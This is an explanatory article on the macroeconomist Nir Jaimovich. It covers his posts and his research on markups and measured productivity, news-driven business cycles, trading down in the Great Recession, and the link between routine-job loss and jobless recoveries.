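# The career and research of Nir Jaimovich, from business cycles to automation

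## Training, university posts and first research

Nir Jaimovich is a macroeconomist at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD). He studies the business cycle, the alternation of expansions and recessions in an economy's output and employment. In his first papers, he studied what causes booms and recessions. In later ones, he studied what happens to workers whose jobs follow routines that machines can carry out. Economists of automation cite him for this later work. With Henry Siu, a frequent co-author, he linked the long decline of such jobs to recessions and to the weak hiring after them. In the UBS Center's *Interview with Prof. Nir Jaimovich* (2017), he said that economists had traditionally studied long-run change and short-run effects almost separately. He said his own work ties swings in employment to slow processes such as demographic change and the arrival of new technologies.

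A few terms come up throughout that work. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that measured labor and capital do not account for. Economists often take a rise in TFP as a sign of better technology, and Jaimovich's first papers are about how far they should. In a general equilibrium model, households, firms and markets all adjust to one another, so prices and wages are results of the model rather than assumptions.

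A routine occupation consists mostly of repetitive tasks that follow set instructions, whether manual, like operating a machine, or cognitive, like entering data. The category matters for automation because new technologies can perform such tasks, as Jaimovich (2015) points out in *The changing nature of business cycles*. A non-routine occupation needs flexibility, judgment or dealing with people. Managers do non-routine cognitive work, usually for high pay, and care assistants do non-routine manual work, usually for low pay. Most routine jobs pay mid-level wages, and job polarization is the shift of employment from them to high-wage and low-wage occupations. One cause is routine-biased technological change, which replaces labor in routine tasks more than in others. A jobless recovery is a period after a recession in which output grows again but employment does not.

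### Degrees, posts and affiliations

Jaimovich earned a B.A. at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and then a doctorate in economics at Northwestern University, according to his Minneapolis Fed staff profile. RePEc Genealogy, a record of economists' advisers and students, dates the doctorate to 2004 and lists Martin Eichenbaum as his adviser. He and Eichenbaum later co-wrote papers on how firms set prices.

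Jaimovich began teaching at UCSD in 2004, then moved to Stanford in 2006, Duke in 2010 and the Marshall School of Business at the University of Southern California (USC) in 2015. The years for Stanford, Duke and USC are less secure than the other dates because they come from *Nir Jaimovich*, an entry on the course-listing site Coursalytics, but they fit the better records. UCSD's *Welcome Professor, Nir Jaimovich* lists the posts in the same order, without years for these three. *Firm dynamics, markup variations, and the business cycle* (Jaimovich and Floetotto, 2008) gives Stanford as an affiliation, and the research essay of November 2015 places him at USC.

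On July 1, 2017 he became professor of economics at the University of Zurich, with an affiliation to its UBS Center. In July 2022 he returned to San Diego, where he holds the Anonymous Family Chancellor Endowed Chair in Macroeconomics. UCSD recruited him as a "Target of Excellence" hire, a position it creates for prominent scholars.

Jaimovich has been affiliated with the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main American network of academic economists, and its European counterpart, the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR). The 2008 article and the 2012 working paper with Siu on jobless recoveries list his NBER affiliation, while the published version of the working paper, from 2020, lists the CEPR. A Zurich biography, CRSA's *Prof. Nir Jaimovich, PhD*, describes him as a CEPR research fellow who had been an NBER research associate before the move. The Minneapolis Fed lists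 him with both networks, but gives the CEPR's full name as the "Center for Economic and Policy Research", which is an unrelated think tank in Washington.

According to Coursalytics, he headed a group on price dynamics at the NBER with Bob Hall. He is also a consultant at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. He was a managing editor of the *Review of Economic Studies*, a leading general economics journal, from July 2021 to June 2025, according to the journal's *Managing Editors* list, although some of his profiles still list him as an editor.

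### Firm entry, markups and measured productivity

Real business cycle models are general equilibrium models in which technology shocks drive booms and recessions. Researchers commonly infer those shocks from changes in measured total factor productivity (TFP). But measured TFP tends to fall in recessions, and it is hard to believe that firms' technology gets worse every few years. Bob Hall's 1986 work started a literature that treats part of the change in measured TFP as a result of the business cycle rather than its cause.

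Jaimovich's early research belongs to that literature. Jaimovich (2004), *The macroeconomics implications of firm dynamics and markup variations*, examined the entry and exit of firms as a source of fluctuations. The year and subject suggest that this is his doctoral thesis, though the library record does not label it as one. He then published two journal articles on the same mechanism, one alone in 2007 and one with Max Floetotto in 2008.

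The mechanism runs from entry to competition to productivity. The algebra is short, and Floetotto, Jaimovich and Pruitt, in *Markup Variation and Endogenous Fluctuations in the Price of Investment Goods*, lay it out in a 2009 note that extends the 2008 model to two sectors. Take an industry in which N firms make slightly different versions of one product. Buyers switch easily between the versions, and less easily to the product of some other industry. Let a stand for the elasticity of demand between versions (the percentage of sales a firm loses when its price rises by 1%) and b for the smaller elasticity between industries. Each firm then faces an elasticity e of

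e = a − (a − b)/N

When a firm is alone in its industry, e equals b. As the number of rivals grows, e rises towards a. This is because a firm with few rivals raises the industry's average price when it raises its own, so its product looks less expensive relative to the alternatives than it otherwise would. This effect disappears when there are many rivals.

A profit-maximizing firm sets its markup, the ratio of price to the cost of making one more unit, at e/(e − 1). In an invented example where a is 8 and b is 2, e rises from 5 to 6 when a third firm joins two others, so the markup falls from 1.25 to 1.20.

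The step to productivity depends on overhead. Each firm uses up a fixed amount of its own product every period, however much it sells. Entry costs nothing, so firms keep coming in until profits are zero, at which point the margin over cost exactly pays for the overhead. At a markup of 1.25, overhead swallows a fifth of everything firms produce. At 1.20 it swallows a sixth, because each firm has to sell more to cover the same fixed amount, and a larger share of production reaches customers. Adding up all the firms gives

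Y = (z/μ) × K^α × H^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K capital, H hours of work, z the level of technology, μ the markup, and α the weight of capital in production. A statistician who divides output by the combined inputs gets z/μ and records it as TFP. In the example, measured TFP rises by about 4% although z is unchanged.

A boom in this model is therefore partly self-reinforcing. Better technology makes production more profitable, so more firms enter. The added competition lowers markups, and measured TFP rises by more than technology did. In a recession, firms exit, markups rise, and measured TFP falls by more than technology does.

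Jaimovich and Floetotto estimate that around 40% of the movements in measured TFP come from this interaction between entry and competition. To separate this part from technology, they need to know how the markup changes over time. Nobody observes the markup directly, so they use their model to infer it from output. In the model, when output is 1% above trend, the markup is below its average by a percentage that depends only on the average markup and the ease of substitution within an industry. With values for these two, a researcher can compute the markup, remove its effect from TFP and treat the remainder as technology.

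In a parallel exercise, Floetotto and colleagues ask why investment goods, such as machines, get cheaper relative to consumption goods in booms. They need two numbers, the average markup and the ease of substitution. They set the average markup at 1.3, similar to the one in the 2008 paper. They estimate the ease of substitution from how strongly the number of business establishments responds to output, using quarterly US data on thirteen industry groups from 1992 to 2007. This method has the advantage of requiring no assumptions about how households behave. Investment varies more over the business cycle than consumption does, so entry and markups also vary more in the investment sector. They attribute about a quarter of the movement in the relative price to this difference, whereas earlier researchers tended to attribute the movement to technical progress in making machines.

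If 40% is about right, treating all measured TFP as technology overstates the size of technology shocks. According to the abstract of the working-paper version, also titled *Firm Dynamics, Markup Variations, and the Business Cycle*, technology shocks therefore directly cause a substantially smaller share of output fluctuations. They can still matter a good deal indirectly, because firm entry magnifies any shock.

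The 40% figure is inferred from a model in which markups must fall when firms enter, and economists do not agree that markups fall in booms. Theory calls for comparing price with marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), but the available data mostly contain average cost, and researchers using different methods have found markups moving in both directions over the cycle. If markups rise in booms, this channel would lower measured TFP in good times instead of raising it. The model also assumes that all firms, including new ones, are the same size. Real entrants are usually small, so a rise in the number of firms probably overstates the new competition that incumbents face. The argument that the business cycle distorts measured TFP seems solid, but the 40% figure is better treated as a sign that the distortion could be large.

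The 2007 article applies the same mechanism to booms that start only from a change in belief. If people come to expect good times although technology has not changed, they invest and work more, production expands, firms enter and markups fall. Wages and the return on capital in this model equal what an extra unit of labor or capital produces, divided by the markup, so lower markups raise both. Additional capital ordinarily lowers its own return, but if the fall in markups outweighs this effect, people earn the returns they expected. Economists call such self-fulfilling shifts in belief "sunspots".

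In *Firm Dynamics and Markup Variations* (2007), Jaimovich ran his model with changes in beliefs as the only shocks, using parameter values he considered empirically plausible. The model reproduced the main regularities of postwar US business cycles and accounted for 65% of the fluctuations in measured TFP. This figure is compatible with the later paper's 40% because the two measure different things. The 40% comes from dividing the observed movements of TFP between two sources, while the 65% is how much a single source could explain if it were the only one. The 2007 result shows that beliefs could produce cycles resembling the American ones, but leaves open whether they did. With Sergio Rebelo, Jaimovich went on to study expectations that do have a basis, namely news about future productivity.

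Jaimovich and Floetotto also worked with Nicholas Bloom, Itay Saporta-Eksten and Stephen Terry on "Really Uncertain Business Cycles", which *Econometrica* published in 2018. They studied whether uncertainty about the future can itself cause a downturn. According to the UBS Center, this line of Jaimovich's work shows that measures of uncertainty rise when the economy weakens, and that changes in uncertainty are an important driver of the business cycle.

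### Research since the return to San Diego

The firms in Jaimovich's early model were identical, but much of his recent work is about differences between firms and between people. The IDEAS bibliography of his papers, *Nir Jaimovich*, lists two NBER working papers from this period. He returned to the rise and decline of firms in "The Empirical Distribution of Firm Dynamics and Its Macro Implications" (2023), written with Terry and Nicolas Vincent, this time focusing on how actual firms differ. "The Distributional Impact of Sectoral Supply and Demand Shifts" (2024), written with Nittai Bergman and Saporta-Eksten, is about how the effects of shifts in particular sectors are distributed across the population.

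Jaimovich's most recent publication is about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of income or work. In *Universal Basic Income* (2022), Jaimovich and Saporta-Eksten, with Ofer Setty and Yaniv Yedid-Levi, built a model to compare many versions of such a program and many ways of paying for it. They presented the work in Copenhagen in January 2024 and published the final version in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in September 2026.

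They trace the effects of a UBI through three channels. The largest is taxation. A payment to everyone is expensive, and the higher taxes that fund it make working less worthwhile, so fewer people take part in the labor force. The second largest is saving. People save partly to insure themselves against bad times, and a guaranteed income provides some of that insurance, so they save less and the economy ends up with less capital. The smallest is the payment itself, since people with more income can afford to work less.

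Whether a UBI does harm on balance depends on what it replaces. In the published version, Jaimovich and colleagues find that adding one on top of existing social programs lowers both output and average welfare. Letting it replace part of those programs reduces the harm and raises average welfare. Some households still lose, so this is not a Pareto improvement, which would make some people better off and leave nobody worse off. Whether those losses are acceptable can't be judged from the average. In the Copenhagen slides, Jaimovich and colleagues observed that a UBI would require dramatic changes to taxation, but that for Denmark "the cost is already there". They left open whether Denmark should adopt one.

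## Work with Sergio Rebelo on expectations, prices and consumption

Sergio Rebelo is a macroeconomist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management. The IDEAS bibliography lists papers he and Jaimovich wrote from 2006 to 2020 on expectations, how firms set prices, taxes, and what people buy in a recession. In real economies, consumption, investment and hours worked tend to rise and fall together, and so does employment in different industries. Most standard business cycle models have trouble producing this comovement, a problem that two of the papers, on news and on "trading down", address.

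### Why good news causes a recession in standard models

The idea that expectations drive booms and busts goes back at least to the early twentieth century. Jaimovich and Rebelo returned to it in *Can News about the Future Drive the Business Cycle?* (2009), partly because of the American investment boom of the late 1990s. After 1995, stock analysts raised their forecasts of long-run earnings growth at large companies from about 11.5% a year to 17.7% in 2001. Between 1985 and 2004, investment by these companies moved with the forecasts (a correlation of 0.60) but not with the earnings they later reported (−0.21). One plausible explanation is that firms invested because they expected a lot from new technology, and a recession followed when it disappointed.

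Standard models can't explain this, because in them good news about future productivity causes a recession today. If people learn that productivity will rise in six months, they are richer over their lifetimes, so they want more consumption and more free time. An hour of work produces no more than it did before, so they work less and output falls. With output lower and consumption higher, investment must fall too.

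Jaimovich and Rebelo added three elements to the standard model to reverse this result:

- **Costs of changing investment.** A firm pays a cost when its investment differs from last quarter's. If it expects to invest much more after the new technology arrives, it saves money by starting now and building up gradually.
- **Variable use of capital.** Firms can run their machines harder, at the price of wearing them out faster. Investing today makes it cheaper to invest tomorrow, so existing machines become cheaper to replace and firms use them more intensively. An hour of work then produces more, and firms want more hours.
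- **Preferences with a weak short-run wealth effect.** The wealth effect is the tendency to work less when one feels richer. If it is weak enough, people accept the extra hours, and output rises by enough to allow both more consumption and more investment.

### Jaimovich–Rebelo preferences

The third element has had a life of its own, and economists now call it Jaimovich–Rebelo preferences. In each quarter a person gets utility

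u = [(C − ψN^θ X)^(1−σ) − 1] / (1 − σ)

where

X_t = C_t^γ × X_(t−1)^(1−γ)

C is consumption and N is hours worked. The term ψN^θ X is the burden of work, measured in units of consumption. The parameter ψ sets its overall size, and θ (above 1) sets how steeply it rises with hours. σ governs how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. X is a weighted average of present and past consumption, and γ, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly X adjusts to present consumption.

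When γ is 0, X never changes. People work up to the point where the wage w just makes up for the burden of one more hour, which gives

w = θψN^(θ−1) X

Under the preferences that Greenwood, Hercowitz and Huffman proposed in 1988, the supply of hours does not depend on consumption or wealth, so news affects it today only by changing today's wage. With θ at 1.4, the value in the paper, a 1% rise in the wage raises hours by 2.5%.

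When γ is 1, X equals current consumption, and the condition becomes

w = θψN^(θ−1) × C / (1 − ψN^θ)

If good news raises C while w does not change, N has to fall for the two sides to be equal, which is the problem the paper started from. Rebelo had helped develop this kind of preferences with Robert King and Charles Plosser, also in 1988. The advantage of these preferences is that in the long run, hours stay the same if wages and consumption both double, whereas at γ = 0 hours would keep rising as long as wages did.

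An intermediate γ gives the first behavior in the short run and the second in the long run. Jaimovich and Rebelo set it at 0.001 per quarter. After a permanent rise in consumption, X then closes only about 4% of the gap in ten years, while at γ = 0.25 it closes two thirds in one year. At first, people even have a small incentive to work more, because the coming rise in X will make work more of a burden later than it is now.

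With these settings, Jaimovich and Rebelo simulated news of a permanent 1% improvement in technology two quarters ahead. Consumption, investment, output and hours all rose before the improvement arrived. The whole economy can expand on news about TFP with γ as high as 0.65, and on news about the technology of making investment goods with γ as high as 0.40. But for the industries that make consumption goods and investment goods to expand together, γ has to be below about 0.006, so the short-run wealth effect must be almost zero. Jaimovich and Rebelo cite a study of lottery winners by Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote, who found that prizes of $15,000 a year for twenty years did not change how much people worked. This finding supports a weak wealth effect, but not a figure as exact as 0.006.

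In the model, good news also lowered the value of firms, because it made their existing capital cheaper to replace. Jaimovich and Rebelo could fix this problem by giving firms another valuable input that they can't expand, such as their organization.

They then tested whether the model produces realistic business cycles. In their simulations, the technology for making investment goods either stays the same or improves, and people receive forecasts about as reliable as those of professional forecasters. Recessions still occur, typically when technology is improving quickly but people learn that it is about to slow down. Jaimovich and Rebelo (2006) called this "lackluster news" in the first version of the paper. The simulated economy had 9 recessions, which were shallower than the 14 in the US data from 1947 to 2004.

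In the same simulations, however, output varied slightly more without news than with it, and the model still produced 9 recessions when people received no news. Jaimovich and Rebelo suggest that better information may have helped calm the US economy after 1983. Their paper establishes that news can set off a boom, but finding out how often it does takes other evidence.

### The dispute over how much news matters

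Paul Beaudry and Franck Portier found in 2006 that good news about productivity, as reflected in stock prices, came before broad expansions and explained about half of the unpredictable movement in output and hours. Barsky and Sims (2011) challenged this in *News Shocks and Business Cycles*. They used a series for total factor productivity (TFP) that corrects for how intensively firms use machines and workers, and set aside each quarter's surprise change in it. From the remaining surprises in the data, they extracted the combination that best predicted TFP over the next ten years and treated it as news.

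Barsky and Sims found that after good news about future TFP, consumption rose but output, hours and investment fell at first, much as in the standard model that Jaimovich and Rebelo had tried to fix. News alone did not explain the fall in output in four of the six US recessions between 1961 and 2007. Barsky and Sims acknowledge that their measure may also include other things that raise future TFP, such as research spending. If so, news itself matters even less than they estimate.

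Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (2012), in *What's News in Business Cycles*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by estimating a full general equilibrium model of the postwar United States. The model has Jaimovich–Rebelo preferences and seven kinds of shock, each with a part that people learn about four or eight quarters ahead. These anticipated parts accounted for about half of the fluctuations in output, consumption, investment and employment. Their earlier version, with fewer kinds of shock, had put the share at more than two thirds, so the estimate depends a good deal on the model.

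Part of the disagreement is about what counts as news. Barsky and Sims looked only at TFP, while Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe also included news about government spending, wages and investment technology. News about investment technology may matter most. Nadav Ben Zeev found that it does make the main parts of the economy rise together and is the major force behind US business cycles. He and Hashmat Khan had found the same by applying Barsky and Sims's method to investment technology instead of TFP.

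Another part of the disagreement is about how to calculate the contribution of news. Sims (2016), in *What's News in News?*, pointed out that the usual calculation attributes to news everything that follows from it, including what happens after the expected change arrives. In his toy economy, output depends only on current productivity, so news has no effect until it comes true. If half of the changes in productivity are known a year ahead, the usual calculation still attributes half of the long-run variation in output to news.

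Sims then returned to Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe's model, where anticipated shocks explain 40% of the variance of output growth. He attributed only about 10 percentage points of this to people reacting in advance, and the other 30 to changes that had already taken place. His split somewhat understates the effect of reacting in advance, since investment made in anticipation keeps affecting output later, but an alternative method gave similar results.

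In *Whither News Shocks?*, Barsky, Basu and Lee (2015) again found that hours and investment typically fall at first after good news about TFP, although in some versions of their estimates activity then rises somewhat ahead of productivity. Most of this evidence therefore goes against booms driven by news about TFP. The case for booms driven by news about investment technology is better, and news also plays a larger role there in Jaimovich and Rebelo's model. In their simulations, most of the rise in output came when people heard about better investment technology, whereas for TFP most of it came when the improvement arrived.

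### Prices and taxes

Jaimovich and Rebelo also worked with Martin Eichenbaum, Jaimovich's former adviser, on why prices are slow to respond to the economy. In *Reference Prices, Costs, and Nominal Rigidities* (2011), they used weekly scanner data from a large American retailer. The retailer changed its prices about once every two weeks, but most of these changes were short departures from a "reference price", the most common price of a product in a given quarter. Reference prices lasted about a year on average, so counting every price change makes prices seem much more flexible than they are.

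In *Nonlinear Effects of Taxation on Growth* (2017), Jaimovich and Rebelo built a model in which low taxes barely affect long-run growth but high taxes greatly reduce it. This would explain why economists find little relation between tax rates and growth across countries.

### Trading down in the Great Recession

In the recession that began in 2007, many households bought cheaper versions of the same things. Jaimovich, Rebelo and Arlene Wong studied how this affected jobs, while Jaimovich was also working with Siu on a different explanation of weak employment, the loss of routine jobs. *Trading Down and the Business Cycle* (Jaimovich, Rebelo and Wong, 2015) starts from two facts: low-priced firms gained market share between 2007 and 2012, and they employ fewer people per dollar of sales.

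To establish this, they had to sort firms by quality, using price as a stand-in. For most shops and restaurants they took price ratings from Yelp, where users rate a business from one to four dollar signs. They looked up each chain in the 18 largest US cities and sorted firms into low, middle and high tiers. For general stores they used the US retail census, which separates dollar stores, discount department stores and full-price stores. For manufacturers they used the confidential records behind the government's producer price index, and compared each firm's prices with the median for the same product. Employment and sales data came mostly from Compustat, a database of company accounts.

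In 2012, for example, middle-tier clothing stores employed 9.2 people per million dollars of sales, low-tier stores 6.5, and high-tier stores 15.1. When customers move a million dollars of spending from the middle tier to the low tier, 2.7 jobs disappear although total spending is the same. Shifts away from the high tier eliminate more jobs. Between 2007 and 2012 the low tier gained 4.3 percentage points of the clothing market, while the middle tier lost 0.6 and the high tier 3.7. For every $100 million of clothing sales, these changes add about 28 jobs in the low tier and remove about 6 in the middle tier and 56 in the high tier, a net loss of roughly 33.

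For each industry, Jaimovich and colleagues multiplied 2012 sales by the number of workers per dollar of sales in each tier, once using the market shares of 2012 and once using those of 2007. They attributed the difference to trading down. In 2015 they estimated that trading down accounted for 22 to 36% of the fall in employment, which Jaimovich summarized as "a quarter to a third". In a revised manuscript of *Trading Down and the Business Cycle*, Jaimovich, Rebelo and Wong (2018) raised the estimate to about half.

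| Estimate, 2007–2012 | Fall in employment | Due to trading down | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 version, shops, restaurants and hotels | 7.9% | 2.6 points | 33% |
| 2018 version, shops and restaurants | 3.4% | 3.0 points | 88% |
| 2018 version, manufacturing | 8.6% | 4.7 points | 54% |

The effect of trading down in shops and restaurants hardly changed between the two versions. The share rose mainly because the measured fall in employment was less than half as large in the later version.

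The 88% overstates the recession's effect, because customers were already moving to cheaper stores before it began. To correct for this, Jaimovich and colleagues extended the 2004–2007 trend in market shares to 2012 and calculated that employment would have fallen by 2.38% under that trend. They attribute 58% of the actual fall to trading down caused by the recession, and 30% to the earlier trend.

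These two figures appear to be the wrong way round. Employment would have fallen by 0.39% if market shares had stayed at their 2007 levels and by 2.38% if they had followed their trend, so the trend accounts for 1.99 points. The actual fall was 3.39%, so the recession accounts for the remaining 1.01 points, or 30% of the total. The manufacturing figure of 54% doesn't resolve this, because too many price records from before 2007 lacked the units needed to calculate a trend. The abstract of the version published in 2019 gives no number, only "a substantial fraction". "A quarter to a third" still seems the safer summary for shops and restaurants.

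Other choices also affect the estimates. When Jaimovich and colleagues measured workers against gross margin (sales minus the cost of the goods sold) instead of sales, the share for shops and restaurants was 37%. When they ended the period in 2009, the share was 20% for shops and restaurants and 16% for manufacturing. They also had to leave out education, health care, government, finance and construction. They calculate that even if nobody traded down in those sectors, trading down explains at least 21% of the fall in total employment, though this bound may be too high if the trend correction is indeed reversed.

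A more basic limit is that the method is an accounting exercise rather than a test of cause and effect. It takes total sales as given and changes only how they are divided among firms. But households that had insisted on better clothes might have bought fewer of them or cut back on something else, and some jobs would have been lost anyway. Jaimovich and colleagues checked one related possibility, that people moved from luxuries to necessities, and found almost no effect on employment. Spending on both restaurants and cars falls in recessions, for instance, but restaurants need many workers per dollar and car purchases need few.

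To go beyond accounting, they built a general equilibrium model in which households choose quality as well as quantity. They simulated a fall in productivity large enough to reproduce the shift towards low-priced firms. In the model, hours worked in producing consumption goods fell by 4.8%, compared with 2.7% without the shift in quality, so trading down explained 43% of the fall.

The model also helps with the comovement problem from the 2009 paper on news. When the rest of the economy shrinks, hours in the consumption industries fall too, as they do in the data, whereas they would rise if consumers could not choose quality. One reason is that the choice of quality weakens the wealth effect. People who earn more can buy better things as well as more things, so they tire less quickly of extra income and are more willing to work for it. In 2009 Jaimovich and Rebelo had to build a weak wealth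 effect directly into preferences, but in this model much of it follows from the choice of quality.

Jaimovich, Rebelo and colleagues found in *Trading Up and the Skill Premium* (2019) that high-quality goods take more skilled labor to produce than low-quality ones. When households grow richer and buy better goods, demand shifts towards skilled workers, which may widen the pay gap between them and other workers.

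## Work with Henry Siu on age, recessions and the loss of routine jobs

Henry Siu is an economist at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver. He and Jaimovich have written together since at least 2006, when they presented an early version of *The Young, the Old, and the Restless* at a conference (Siu and Jaimovich 2006). That paper is about whether a young workforce makes booms and recessions larger. Their best-known work together is about why employment recovered so slowly after the American recessions of 1991, 2001 and 2009.

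### Age and the size of booms and recessions

Young people's hours of work rise and fall much more over the business cycle than those of people in mid-career, so a country with a younger workforce should have larger swings in total employment and output. The US economy became steadier in the 1980s as the baby boomers grew older, which seems to fit. But a lot else changed in those years, and researchers can't separate the causes using the history of one country.

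In *The Young, the Old, and the Restless*, Jaimovich and Siu (2009) therefore compared the G7 countries, which all went through large demographic changes after the Second World War, but at different times and in different ways. This let them test whether the size of each country's business cycles changed along with the age of its workforce. They found a large and statistically significant effect, and calculated that demographic change accounts for about one-fifth to one-third of the decline in US volatility. However, seven countries are a small sample for studying a process as slow as aging.

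Young people's hours may vary so much because young people are more willing to change how much they work, or because firms change their demand for young workers more. Jaimovich, Pruitt and Siu (2013), in *The Demand for Youth*, used wages to distinguish between these explanations. If young people were more flexible, small changes in pay would produce large changes in their hours, so their wages should be relatively stable. But both their hours and their wages vary more than those of older workers, which suggests that firms' demand for young workers varies more.

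In the working-paper version, Jaimovich, Pruitt and Siu (2009) explained the difference in demand by "capital-experience complementarity", meaning that machines and experienced workers are most productive together. Firms can't change their stock of machines quickly, so their demand for experienced workers is fairly steady, while their demand for young workers varies more. With the parameters they estimated, total hours in the model varied nearly as much as output. Standard models tend to produce smaller swings in hours.

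Siu and Jaimovich also worked with Martin Gervais and Yaniv Yedid-Levi on why young people have higher unemployment in both recessions and booms. According to Equitable Growth's *Youth unemployment, finding a career, and labor market churn*, their answer is that young people are still looking for the right career.

In the 2017 interview with the UBS Center, Jaimovich mentioned two slow processes, aging and automation. In his work with Siu on age, aging changes the size of swings in employment. In their work on routine jobs, the influence also runs the other way, because recessions speed up automation.

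### Recoveries without jobs

In his 2015 research essay, Jaimovich wrote that he wanted to understand why the US labor market had done so badly since the Great Recession. He had two explanations, and both can be true. One was trading down. The other, from his work with Siu, is about which jobs disappear in a recession and why they don't come back.

Jaimovich and Siu (2012) first made the argument about routine jobs in a working paper, *The Trend is the Cycle*. They revised it in 2014 and again in 2018, by then under the title *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, and the *Review of Economics and Statistics* published it in 2020. They also wrote a report for policy readers, *Jobless Recoveries* (2015), for the think tank Third Way.

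Jaimovich and Siu used monthly data from the government's household survey, starting in July 1967 and, in the paper's 2018 revision, ending in December 2017. For each month they divided the number of jobs by the population aged 16 and over. They counted sales, office, production, transport, construction and repair jobs as routine, and management, professional and service jobs as non-routine.

Employment per person began to rise about four months after the recessions that ended in 1970, 1975 and 1982, but took 21 months on average after those that ended in 1991, 2001 and 2009. The recovery in output slowed much less. Output regained half of its losses within seven months on average in the early recessions and nine in the recent ones.

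Routine employment per person was roughly constant until the late 1980s. It then fell by about a quarter from its 1990 peak, a loss of 8 jobs for every 100 people. Jaimovich and Siu calculated that 88% of the fall happened around the three recessions between 1990 and 2017, counting from six months before each recession began to six months after it ended. Those windows add up to 70 months, about a fifth of the period. In the 2012 version of the paper, which used data to the end of 2011, they had calculated 92% instead of 88%.

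The 88% is weaker evidence than it appears, because a steady loss of jobs to technology could produce the same steps. Suppose technology eliminates 1% of routine jobs every year, and a recession eliminates another 6%, which return over the next six years. Routine employment then drops by about 7% in the recession and stays flat throughout the expansion, so all of the net loss falls in the recession. In the 2012 abstract, Jaimovich and Siu wrote that job polarization "is not a gradual process". By 2014, they had softened this to the claim that it "has an important cyclical component", which is easier to defend.

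The lack of a rebound is better evidence. After the early recessions, routine employment was growing again within seven months. In the two years after each of the three recent ones, it fell by a further 1.8%, 2.8% and 2.3%. A steady decline would have caused about the same losses, so almost no rebound offset the decline, even after 2009, when routine employment had just fallen by 11.8%.

To measure how much this affected total employment, Jaimovich and Siu asked what would have happened if routine jobs had recovered as they used to. They took the average path of routine employment in the two years after the three early recessions, scaled it to match the initial fall in each recent one, and added it to the actual number of non-routine jobs. On this calculation, total employment would have started to rise after five months in 1991 and 2001 and after seven in 2009, so none of the three recoveries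 would have been jobless. When they instead gave non-routine jobs their old recovery pattern, total employment did not clearly recover.

Like the trading-down estimates, this calculation is an accounting exercise that takes the number of non-routine jobs as given. But some people who lost routine jobs presumably moved into non-routine ones, and would not have done so if their old jobs had returned. The weakness after the recession ended in 2009 also extended beyond routine work, with non-routine employment falling by another 1.8% in the following sixteen months.

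### The comparison of US states

States differ in their share of routine jobs, which allows a more direct test. In a comparison that Jaimovich described in 2015, he and Siu measured each state's share of routine jobs before the recessions of 1982 and 2009, and its growth in employment per person in the first year after each recession. They controlled for the share of the state's output that came from goods-producing industries and the share of its population with little education.

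In both the 1982 and 2009 recessions, states with more routine jobs lost more employment. These states recovered more strongly than other states after the first recession but more weakly after the second. Jaimovich and Siu measured each state's share of routine jobs beforehand, so the recovery can't have caused it. Other differences between states could still explain part of the result, such as how badly the housing crash hit each of them before 2009.

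In the 2018 revision, Jaimovich and Siu used a simpler exercise without these controls. They identified 34 states that were in recession around 1982 and 35 around 2009. Within two years of the 1982 recession, the median state had gained jobs equal to 156% of those it had lost. After 2009, employment in the median state fell further, by a quarter of the recession's losses, and only 8 states gained any jobs. If routine employment had recovered after 2009 in the same proportion as in 1982, the median state would have gained jobs equal to 128% of its losses. The exercise shows that the national pattern was widespread, but it repeats the national accounting at the state level, so the comparison with controls is a better test of whether routine jobs are the cause.

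### How steady technical change can destroy jobs in bursts

The accounting does not explain why technology, which improves fairly steadily, would eliminate jobs mainly in recessions. In the 2012 version, Jaimovich and Siu built a search-and-matching model to explain this. In such models, firms pay to advertise vacancies, unemployed people look for work, and matching them takes time. In their model, workers with routine skills can look for another routine job or for a job in which they would learn non-routine work. Technical change steadily raises the output of non-routine jobs but does not change the output of routine ones.

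A routine job lasts as long as the firm and the worker are jointly better off keeping it than ending it. Their joint gain S from keeping it is

S_t = f_t − z − v_t + β(1 − δ) × S_(t+1)

Here f is what the job produces, z is what the worker would get while unemployed (such as benefits), and v is the value of being free to look for another job. β is the weight people give to the next period, and δ is the chance that the job ends for an unrelated reason.

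As non-routine work becomes more productive, unemployed routine workers eventually switch to looking for non-routine jobs. After that, a further rise in v slowly reduces S. Without a recession, routine jobs would then disappear gradually, at the rate δ, because nobody who loses one looks for another.

A recession lowers f for a while. If this pushes S to zero or below, firms and workers end the remaining routine jobs all at once. When productivity returns to normal, output jumps because people in non-routine jobs immediately produce more, but employment does not, because the people who lost routine jobs are now looking for work that is hard for them to get. Without the technical change, they would look for routine jobs again, and employment would recover along with output.

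Jaimovich and Siu built slow hiring into this model by assuming that it is expensive for firms to advertise non-routine jobs to people without experience. They regard this cost as a stand-in for real obstacles, such as the time people need to retrain, move or give up on an occupation that no longer hires. They say the model is more useful for understanding the mechanism than for measuring it, because standard models of this type produce much smaller swings in unemployment than real economies have. They kept a version of the model in 2014, but the 2018 revision contains only the empirical work.

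### Manufacturing, education and other ways of sorting jobs

Routine jobs make up 68% of employment in manufacturing and 44% in the economy as a whole, and manufacturing employment also stopped recovering after recessions. The pattern could therefore just reflect the decline of factories. To check this, Jaimovich and Siu repeated their calculation with manufacturing in place of routine jobs. The table shows how many months total employment per person took, or would have taken, to return to its level at the end of the recession.

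| Recession ending in | Actual | If routine jobs had recovered as before | If manufacturing had recovered as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 31 | 10 | 23 |
| 2001 | 55 | 10 | more than 24 |
| 2009 | more than 54 | 18 | more than 24 |

Manufacturing makes little difference because it has made up less than 10% of employment in recent years. It accounts for 37% of the routine jobs lost since 1990, and construction for another 6%, so more than half of the loss happened in other industries.

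People with the same education fared very differently depending on their occupation. This answers a similar objection, that routine workers are just workers with little education, who always suffer most in recessions. Among high school graduates, routine employment per person fell by 3.6%, 4.0% and 13.2% in the three recent recessions, while non-routine employment never fell by more than 0.9%. Among people with some college education but no degree, routine employment has fallen by 7% since 1990 and non-routine employment has risen by 24%.

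The result might also depend on which jobs count as routine. Jaimovich and Siu found the same steps when they used a stricter index of routine tasks and when they left out construction jobs. In *The Cyclical Component of Labor Market Polarization and Jobless Recoveries in the US*, Gaggl and Kaufmann (2015) used no information about tasks and grouped occupations only by how employment in them moved over time, in quarterly data from 1976 to 2013. The two resulting groups almost exactly matched routine and non-routine jobs. The behavior of both groups changed around 1990, and Gaggl and Kaufmann estimate that without that change, employment would have recovered significantly more strongly after the three recent recessions.

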